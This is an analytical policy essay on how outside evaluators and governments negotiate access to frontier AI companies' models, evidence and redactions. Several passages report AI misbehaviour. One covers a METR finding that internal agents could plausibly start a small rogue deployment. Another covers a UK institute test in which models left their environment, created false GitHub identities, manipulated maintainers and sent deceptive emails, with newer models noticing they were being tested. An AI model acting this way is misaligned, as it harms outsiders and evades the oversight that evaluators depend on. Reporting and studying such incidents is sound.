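Anthropic has let METR examine the company's arguments about risk and some of the evidence behind them. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the models themselves that contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR had more access than in any of its earlier evaluations, and it agreed with the company's assessment.

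The stakes were low, however. Anthropic (2025) described the review as a pilot of a possible accountability process, and its safety policy did not yet depend on the report because Opus 4 had not reached the relevant threshold. A company is probably more willing to share its files when a bad review can't delay a product.

Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again gave METR the unredacted text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes what Anthropic redacted and judges most of the evidence clearly presented, though some points needed more analysis. Anthropic revised its report between February 11 and March 3, 2026. METR (2026) published a review of each version, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed.

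METR (2026) was harsher about Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff about their use of AI, and METR found problems with the sample size, the wording and how finely the questions distinguished between answers. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this one. METR's continuing relationship with Anthropic did not stop it from publishing this unfavourable review.

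That report contained no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. Yet it relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the staff survey, which the public could see only in summary. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. Counting redactions is therefore a poor way to measure what the public can check, because it misses evidence that a company never put in its report.

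### The pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot of the company-wide approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. It also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. None had the right to approve the report.

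METR's main conclusion was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. The agents did not have the means to make one very hard to stop. Four companies had agreed to a process that let METR publish this unwelcome conclusion without their permission, which is a point in favour of voluntary agreements.

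But the conclusion applied to the companies collectively, so each had less to lose than if it had been named individually. METR also tried not to invite comparisons of their capabilities or safety. Unravelling depends on such comparisons, because a company with good safeguards gains from disclosing them only if readers can then distinguish it from the others. Avoiding comparisons probably made it easier for all four companies to take part, but it also removed a reason for the safest to disclose more.

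Any company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers know that four companies stayed, but they can't tell whether a fifth began the process, disliked what METR found and withdrew. If one did, the report may be accurate about the other four and still give too favourable a picture of the industry. The right to withdraw can also affect the report when no company uses it, because a company unhappy with its private report can threaten to withdraw everything it has shared, and an evaluator that wants to publish has reason to accommodate it. METR does not describe any such threat.

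Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a specific redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were left out without a note. METR stated that, except where it marked otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. That helps readers who share its view of what is important, but others cannot tell which missing details they might have weighed differently.

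METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it acknowledged that this had affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. The results included the silent exit and a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases, METR left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

It is sensible for an evaluator to leave out weak claims, as long as it applies the same test to flattering ones. Suppose a review produces ten doubtful findings, five favourable to the company and five unfavourable, and the evaluator drops one favourable finding and four unfavourable ones. The findings it publishes are then four to one in the company's favour, although it has not altered any of them. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it selected findings this unevenly. It also wants future assessments to have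 clearer standards for what the assessor and the public should see.

### Anthropic's research speed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI development. The evaluators were at the company from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff, which over eleven weeks comes to roughly half a year of one person's work.

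The evaluators had far deeper access than in earlier reviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's list of what it received (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself). The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, forecasts, headcounts, and spending on AI agents. The evaluators also worked closely with two employees they considered the company's best-informed researchers on measuring acceleration. However, Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received the unreleased models themselves, so it could not test them as it had in the pilot.

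The scope changed during the review. Anthropic shared more than the parties had first planned, but in a few cases it withheld information it considered too sensitive. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. An evaluator without legal powers may benefit from this flexibility, but it cannot insist on a check the company no longer wants.

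Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4.

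Even this evidence depended on internal access. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old pace, but the scores of unreleased models make that much harder to argue. The published figures are still compatible with almost no acceleration or with nearly a tripling. METR settled on a factor of about two partly because of other evidence, much of which readers never saw.

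METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published version, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not publicly describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

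Without the estimates of algorithmic progress, which means getting better results from the same computing power, outsiders can't tell how much of the speed-up comes from better methods. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the following 12 months, but its view of particular bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers without that information have little basis for their own view of whether progress will continue.

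### Anthropic's public claim and its private estimate

METR had also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. In the public version, which Brinsa quotes, Anthropic said AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were no longer capturing further increases in ability. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

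The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was easy to misread. Someone who knows only that a figure lies between 1 and 2 and considers every value equally likely will expect 1.5. A reader who reasoned like the buyers in Grossman's apple example would have guessed closer to 1.97. A company at 1.3 would have said 1.3 to look safer, so the vaguer wording suggests a figure just under 2. That inference is weaker if the company also wants investors to believe its research is fast.

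METR's later finding does not prove the August statement false, because Anthropic's claim concerned AI's contribution, while METR's main estimate covers improvement from all causes. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8, which is still below the threshold of two. Each of these numbers is uncertain by much more than the gap between 1.8 and two. Nobody had a measurement that could distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, although the number in Anthropic's claim made it look precise. A published range would have been easier to assess.

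The threshold still has consequences for the company's own safety policy. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the longer assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Without the private version, METR would have had much less reason to question the public wording.

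### The argument over the redactions

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check. But he wrote that the details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons, and he promised that the company would publish its own analysis.

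The danger of helping others accelerate is a serious reason for secrecy. But secrecy also helps a company against its competitors, so outsiders can't tell which redactions it would have made for safety alone. The danger justifies keeping the evidence from rivals, but it is a much weaker reason to keep it from a government body or a second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality terms. In thezvi's view, the redactions were worth accepting if the assessment could not have happened without them, but Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

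METR recorded Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them. It replied that the public now has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal, given how important the questions are. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. A trusted summary might have been almost as good as the evidence itself if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction, but another expert could reasonably have reached a different conclusion.

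A second opinion can change a reader's estimate considerably. Suppose, for example, that a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has doubled its pace, and believes an evaluator will judge correctly 80% of the time. If the evaluator concludes that the pace has doubled, the reader's estimate should rise to 63%. If a second, equally reliable expert examines the evidence independently and agrees, it should rise to 87%. If the second expert disagrees, it should fall back to 30%. A real second opinion would change the estimate less than this, because experts who study the same files will tend to make some of the same mistakes. Heavy redaction prevents the reader from getting a second opinion at all.

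Conflicts of interest also matter more when there is only one evaluator. According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### More access for the reviewer, less evidence for the public

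In little more than a year, METR went from testing GPT-5 with a checklist to spending eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. The evidence available to the public did not grow as much, and most of the best evidence in the Anthropic case stayed private. The bargaining model predicts roughly this gap between a reviewer's access and the public's evidence when redactions reduce what the developer loses by keeping information secret. In that model, a deal with redactions deters false claims only if the verdict stays public, and METR could publish its verdict on Anthropic.

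Whether Anthropic gave the access in exchange for the redaction right is less clear. It might have opened the same files under narrower terms, since companies sometimes accept more than their opening position suggests. In October 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cited a person familiar with separate talks over evaluators, who said that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

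The terms did not improve steadily either. In the pilot, OpenAI gave up any right to approve the public report, but about three months later it required its approval for the GPT-5.6 Sol post. Perhaps a company considers a report about its own new product riskier than one about the whole industry.

These few cases all involve the same evaluator, METR, which is also the main source on its own agreements. Google and Meta appear only in the pilot. There are no reports of failed talks to compare with the successes. There is also no comparison group of similar companies that faced compulsory review or no review, and METR's tests of the freely downloadable Chinese models don't provide one. AI became more capable and more controversial during the same period, which could have widened access regardless of what the negotiators did.

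### Evaluators inside the companies

In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to work inside OpenAI for three weeks. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers saw internal code and documents and could speak to some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. The evaluators expected greater transparency in future. OpenAI told them that it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

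Anthropic announced different terms on October 15. It is giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, Anthropic is encouraging its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

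How narrow the redactions will be depends on how the categories are defined. UA.News gives customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture as examples of what Anthropic may remove, while Reuters lists the same three as things METR cannot see at all. In the study of research speed, which McCandlish described as separate from this arrangement, Anthropic could remove anything non-public. If the new categories are limited to those three, METR might have been able to publish some of the evidence it lost in November, since estimates of algorithmic progress are neither customer data nor legal advice. But if "architecture" includes training methods, the change may be small.

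The day before the announcement, METR had published its own principles for risk assessment. Reuters summarises METR's proposals as private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would help when employees hold back in front of their managers. METR's reports also rely on the right to tell readers whether a redaction affects its findings. Readers still don't see the missing evidence, but they know which conclusions they would be taking on trust. Charnock and colleagues have since proposed fuller model terms for embedded assessment.

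Other evaluators do not have the same deal. Anthropic is creating three levels of access:

- At the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.
- At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly.
- METR is at the highest level, with similar publication rights and access close to that of an employee.

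SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started at the lowest level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. This gives a new evaluator an incentive to do careful work, and perhaps also to avoid displeasing the company that will decide whether to move it up a level. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own reviewers, which Reuters reports is a concern among experts. If an evaluator negotiates hard over terms, the company may pick another.

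OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News. Using several evaluators would make the company less dependent on one group's judgement, but readers would get a second opinion on a claim only if the evaluators' scopes overlapped. The terms might also let OpenAI delay publication, which matters more when progress is fast. If OpenAI were improving its models at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, it would make about as much progress during a three-month delay as in six months at the earlier rate, and the findings might describe a system the company had already replaced.

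## Testing agreements between AI companies and the US and UK governments

A government has some advantages over METR as a reviewer. Its officials may know secrets about weapons or unpatched software, they can test in classified facilities, and other parts of the government can hurt a company that refuses. But the agencies that do the testing still need the company's consent, so they have to negotiate, as METR does.

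### The US agreements

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In August 2024 the institute announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with regulation imposed in the name of national security. But the centre kept testing for much the same cyber, biological and chemical risks, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

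On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A new administration with new priorities was able to reopen the terms without any change in the law. The full texts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI and Anthropic gained or gave up.

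According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that had not been released. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part. CAISI can also continue to assess a model after its release.

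These are good terms for checking what a model can do. For example, a developer might claim that its model tells a chemist nothing they couldn't find in a library. An official with access to classified weapons research might recognise the one detail in an answer that makes a known recipe work, which a private evaluator may miss.

The number of evaluations is much less informative, because an evaluation could be two days of queries or two months of experiments. NIST's announcement didn't break down the 40 evaluations by model, length or result, so readers can't tell whether any of them found something alarming. NIST also didn't explain what happens after a bad result, beyond a reference to "voluntary product improvements". As in the inspection game, a finding that only the developer and a few officials see is a weak deterrent unless another part of the government acts on it.

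CAISI also looks like a weak negotiator. It has no permanent legal standing and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026). The administration hired a director in April and removed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will now shape or mute the findings, though others think the change could bring the centre more influence and money.

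The centre has been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and by November it had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports on particular AI systems no longer appeared. It still publishes guidance on methods, and in November it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is the administration's preferred term for AI, and "uplift" means the extra help a model gives its user. A shared way to measure uplift could make developers' claims more precise, but it wouldn't show how a given model had scored.

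The closest recent thing to a published set of results comes from Scale AI, a company that sells data and tests to AI developers. In October it released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it had built in partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives the main findings for about 30 frontier models. The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about two-thirds. They usually answered even questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous. The results tell readers something useful about models in general, but readers can't repeat the test because Scale keeps the questions secret. DualChem also doesn't examine any particular developer's safety claim.

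### The June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. By early May the Trump administration was reportedly considering a compulsory review of new models. It instead drafted an order for a voluntary one, but Trump cancelled the signing planned for May 21 because he feared the text would slow American companies. PBS reported that he signed a revised version on June 2 without a ceremony. The cancelled draft would reportedly have given the government 90 days with a model, while the final order allows up to 30.

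Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out how a model comes under review. Officials first develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber abilities and choose a threshold. A developer can then ask whether a model it is building exceeds that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials. A model that exceeds the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners jointly.

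This procedure does not require a developer to ask or to hand over the model, and the order explicitly rules out a compulsory licence. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that Trump could not have created one anyway unless an existing or new act of Congress authorized it.

The order left the details to a framework that several agencies were to design with developers within 60 days. It is unclear how much the developers shaped it. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited the White House in late July to discuss the tests and his company's next models. An official told Rozen on August 3 that the details were final. The next day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others went to the White House to review what Forlini (2026) described as the current draft. The government's copy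 is dated July 31. Most of the companies at that meeting may therefore have been accepting terms that officials had already settled, perhaps after private talks with one or two of them.

The administration told the companies that it would not publish the framework and that it planned a public event to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Outsiders know about its contents from press reports, mainly Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

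| Term | In the executive order | Reported about the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Advanced cyber abilities | Closed, state-of-the-art models that pose national security risks, with neither criterion clearly defined |
| Model version | – | As close to launch-ready as possible |
| Time | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release |
| Reviewers | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from several agencies |
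| Security | Protection of confidential information and intellectual property | Secure facilities, detailed access logs, limits on use by the developer's own staff |
| Publication | Officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | No duty to publish results or to admit taking part |
| After a bad result | No compulsory licence | – |

A dash marks a term on which neither the order nor these reports give details.

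Testing a nearly finished model means the findings apply to something close to what customers will use, but reviewers don't get to test earlier snapshots. Limits on the developer's own staff are more unusual. If they work as described, they would restrict a company's internal use of a powerful model, which most proposals for review before release don't cover.

The publication terms are weaker than those METR obtained in its pilot with four companies, where at least the final report was certain to be public if the companies stayed. Under the government agreements, a developer can receive a bad result and say nothing, or say only that it took part. In early September Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model for review and that the process had been "productive". That description would fit a model that passed easily or one that needed weeks of repairs.

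A developer might truthfully say that the government did not class its model as covered. The NSA can read this as a precise statement about a test score, but everyone else learns almost nothing from it, because they don't know which abilities the test measured or how high the secret threshold was.

### Attempts to get the text published

In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a policy nonprofit, joined the Center for Democracy and Technology and other groups in asking the White House to release the framework. They warned that governing such an important technology without accountability would damage public trust. Protect Democracy, a legal nonprofit, had requested the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group explains that it also wants to know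 which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on.

The government refused on October 30 to release any of the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list of withheld documents that came with the refusal. The framework is seven pages long. Another 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, name the trusted partners that may use a covered model before its release. For the legal authority, the government pointed to a draft of an executive order from May. It argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security and would expose commercial secrets and internal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds in the documents it reviewed in early November.

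According to the list of secret documents, the emails about trusted partners begin on June 25, more than a month before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore already clearing customers for early access before the rules for doing so were finished.

The main criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) is that the NSA director has authority over both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch an error. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, which would not require publishing the tests. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners. The extra step would take time, and government agencies would still make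 the final decision, but classified verdicts would get an independent check, which they currently lack.

### How voluntary the reviews are

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. Five senators described the events in an August 3 letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). On June 12 the department directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it had to switch both models off for everyone. The department cited a security concern but did not disclose it at the time. Later descriptions attributed it to a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The two sides then negotiated in private for 18 days. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26,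 and the department lifted the controls completely on June 30.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on the day Mythos 5 partly returned. It had planned a general launch but said it was limiting access at the government's request. The administration reportedly approved a broad launch on July 8.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer has now seen what the government can do. The center is not an ally of the administration, but a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with quite different politics, had already reached a similar view in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). It is also reasonable to argue that the framework is voluntary, since the order disclaims any licensing power and no developer is known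 to have been penalized simply for declining a review.

In the bargaining model, a threat of this kind should produce a more thorough review only to the extent that signing an agreement makes the penalty less likely. Anthropic had an agreement with CAISI, renegotiated that spring, and still lost its two best models for part of June. Suppose a developer would lose 90 in a shutdown, and the chance of a shutdown is 10% without an agreement and zero with one. The threat is then worth 9, which was enough to deter a false claim in the earlier example. If the chance with an agreement is still 6%, the threat is worth only 0.04 × 90 = 3.6, and the agreed detection probability falls to 0.16, which is too low to deter a false claim. An unpredictable government can therefore get weaker reviews than a predictable one, even if developers fear it greatly.

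Officials can also use the threat to win concessions unrelated to evidence. In June the government obtained a slower launch and some influence over who the first customers were. These may have been sensible precautions, but they did not help anyone outside the talks check a claim about GPT-5.6. The senators asked the administration what its standards were, what legal authority it had, and how a company could present technical evidence or appeal. Their seventh question was about officials informally requesting changes to a model while mentioning a possible penalty. If such requests leave no record, even later investigators might not discover what the parties agreed.

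The administration has since asked companies to arrange more of the checking themselves. On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord on what he called self-policing. It calls for internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and said they would aim to have a board committee review their compliance by January 31. These deadlines make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they don't determine what the auditor may see or publish. Each company will presumably negotiate that with an auditor it has chosen.

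### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has no power to compel access either. Its advantages are money, technical staff and a reputation that can add credibility to developers' model announcements. Altman has said close engagement with the American and British institutes will matter more as models improve. The institute can also test a product once it is on sale, even if the developer doesn't help. This gives it the kind of outside option that improved the deal in the bargaining model.

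The institute also publishes findings that embarrass developers, and sometimes itself. In July 2026 it ran cybersecurity tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with important cyber safeguards switched off and access to the internet. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created false identities on the software-sharing site GitHub, tried to manipulate people who maintain real software, and sent deceptive emails. In the account Nolan reports, the institute said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not 19 separate incidents. It did not fully understand why the models had left the intended test environment, and it began to build better network controls and monitoring.

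These tests could check claims about how well the models hack, but not whether the released products would have blocked the attacks, since the relevant safeguards were off. They also accidentally tested the claim that a model given a legitimate task will not harm outsiders to complete it. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute examined one possible explanation for the attacks, that the model took everything for a simulation. It replayed the scenario with Mythos 5 and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but the rate of attacks did not fall. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so a claim that Anthropic has fixed the problem remains hard to check.

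Readers can verify part of this. GitHub, which neither reviewed nor developed the models, confirmed that the activity had broken its rules. Anthropic published its own assessment and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which suggests that it didn't dispute the findings. The institute is the only source for the number of actions and the results of the replays. Ordinary customers can't repeat the tests, because the tests require the models without their cyber safeguards. Still, readers know the test conditions, what the models did and what the institute got wrong, while they usually know none of this about the American reviews.

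In September and October 2026 the US, which was not a party to the British institute's agreements with companies, reportedly asked them to withhold new models from the institute until American tests were complete, and then reversed its position. The request did not formally change any British agreement, but it could have greatly weakened British testing. If American officials use all of their 30 days and the developer keeps to its launch date, the institute has no time to test the model before release. It might also receive a model that the developer had already changed in response to secret American findings, without knowing what the changes were meant to fix.

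The bargaining example shows how easily a third party can do this. In that example, a developer gained 6 − 30p from an agreement, where p was the probability of detection. If signing or honouring the agreement would displease the US government, and this would reduce the developer's gain by 7, the gain becomes −1 − 30p, which is negative for any value of p. The British institute could offer to test less or redact more and still not get an agreement. It would have to persuade the US government or offer the developer something worth more than that government's goodwill.

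A lasting delay would have hurt the public more than the two governments' similar roles suggest, because the British institute was publishing results while its American counterpart had stopped. As late as mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders did not know whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Access for the state and secrecy for everyone else

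The best argument for these agreements is that they give CAISI access to models that Congress has not empowered it to demand. Within two years the centre had tested dozens, often without safeguards, and all the leading American developers had signed up. A company would probably not have handed over an unprotected version of an unreleased model if it had expected the results to appear in the press. Some secrecy also protects the public, because a published list of what a model can break into would help criminals. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the real use of the framework is to give the government a head start on new cyber abilities, and that the government would want to keep such knowledge private anyway.

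He also thinks the government isn't hiding much, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. This may well be right, but it weakens the case for keeping the procedure secret. If the standards are rudimentary, outside experts could help improve them, but only if they can see them.

Critics object that companies and officials are deciding between themselves what gets tested. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Companies that officials did not brief may not volunteer, because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, seem to fall outside the framework. This spares their developers the work of a review, but some of them worry that customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval. Excluding open-weight models also leaves out the Chinese models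 that most worry US officials. There may be good technical reasons for these choices, but outsiders can't tell whether those reasons or the preferences of the companies present decided them.

On the evidence so far, the agreements have made claims about dangerous abilities easier for the US government to check, but hardly any easier for the public. A classified review can make a claim checkable only by the government, because the tests, the threshold, the score and sometimes even the existence of the review are known only to people with security clearance. The public then has to trust both the government's competence and its motives. Those motives can conflict, since an intelligence agency that discovers a new way to break into computers may want to use it as well as warn people about it.

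Much of the secrecy can't be justified on security grounds. Officials could keep the test questions and the flaws that a model found classified, and still publish who took part, which version the testers examined, for how long, whether safeguards were on, and whether the developer fixed the problems the testers reported. Publishing these facts would do little to help an attacker, but it would expose a developer that had released a model against advice, and some developers might then refuse to take part.

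The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. A classified annex could give people outside the executive branch, such as legislators, enough evidence to judge whether the reviews were adequate, even if the public could not see it.

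## Negotiation under binding law in the European Union and US states

The American and British testing bodies have to ask developers for access, while the European Commission can demand it and fine a developer that refuses. The EU's AI Act still allows for talks before each formal step, and US states with AI laws also leave many terms to negotiation. Binding law changes what each side can expect if the talks fail.

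### Requests, evaluations and commitments in the EU AI Act

The Commission's main powers over general-purpose models are in three consecutive articles of the Act, which its AI Office applies. Under Article 91, the Commission may request the technical documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before sending it, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

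The European Commission's official text of *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The Commission may appoint independent experts, request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and set the deadline. The provider must comply, whereas METR has to negotiate each of these terms.

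Here too the AI Office may first hold a dialogue about the provider's internal tests and safeguards, and good answers may persuade it that testing is unnecessary. That saves time, but the Commission then relies on the company's account of its own tests, much as METR did with OpenAI's checklist. Fines for misleading answers clearly apply to formal requests under Article 91, but it is less clear that they apply to what a company volunteers in a dialogue. The office would therefore be wise to put its most important questions in a formal request.

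Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request risk reduction measures only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If the provider offers, during a dialogue, commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

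The wording of such a settlement determines whether it makes a safety claim easier to check. A company might promise to block requests for help with a certain kind of cyberattack. If the commitment specifies a test, a pass mark and a date, the Commission can later establish whether the company kept the promise. A breach will be hard to prove after the case closes if the company promised only "appropriate safeguards". Article 93 does not require commitments to include a test, nor does it require the Commission to publish them.

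The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Its power to evaluate models takes effect on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The EU has since amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the Commission's consolidated text of July 27, which labels the package's changes, shows none in Articles 92 and 93. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

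By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced any evaluation or binding commitments under these articles. That is weak evidence of inactivity, since a dialogue can take place without outsiders knowing.

### How the Code of Practice left access open

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and about 1,000 participants commented. The experts published three drafts before the final version in July 2025.

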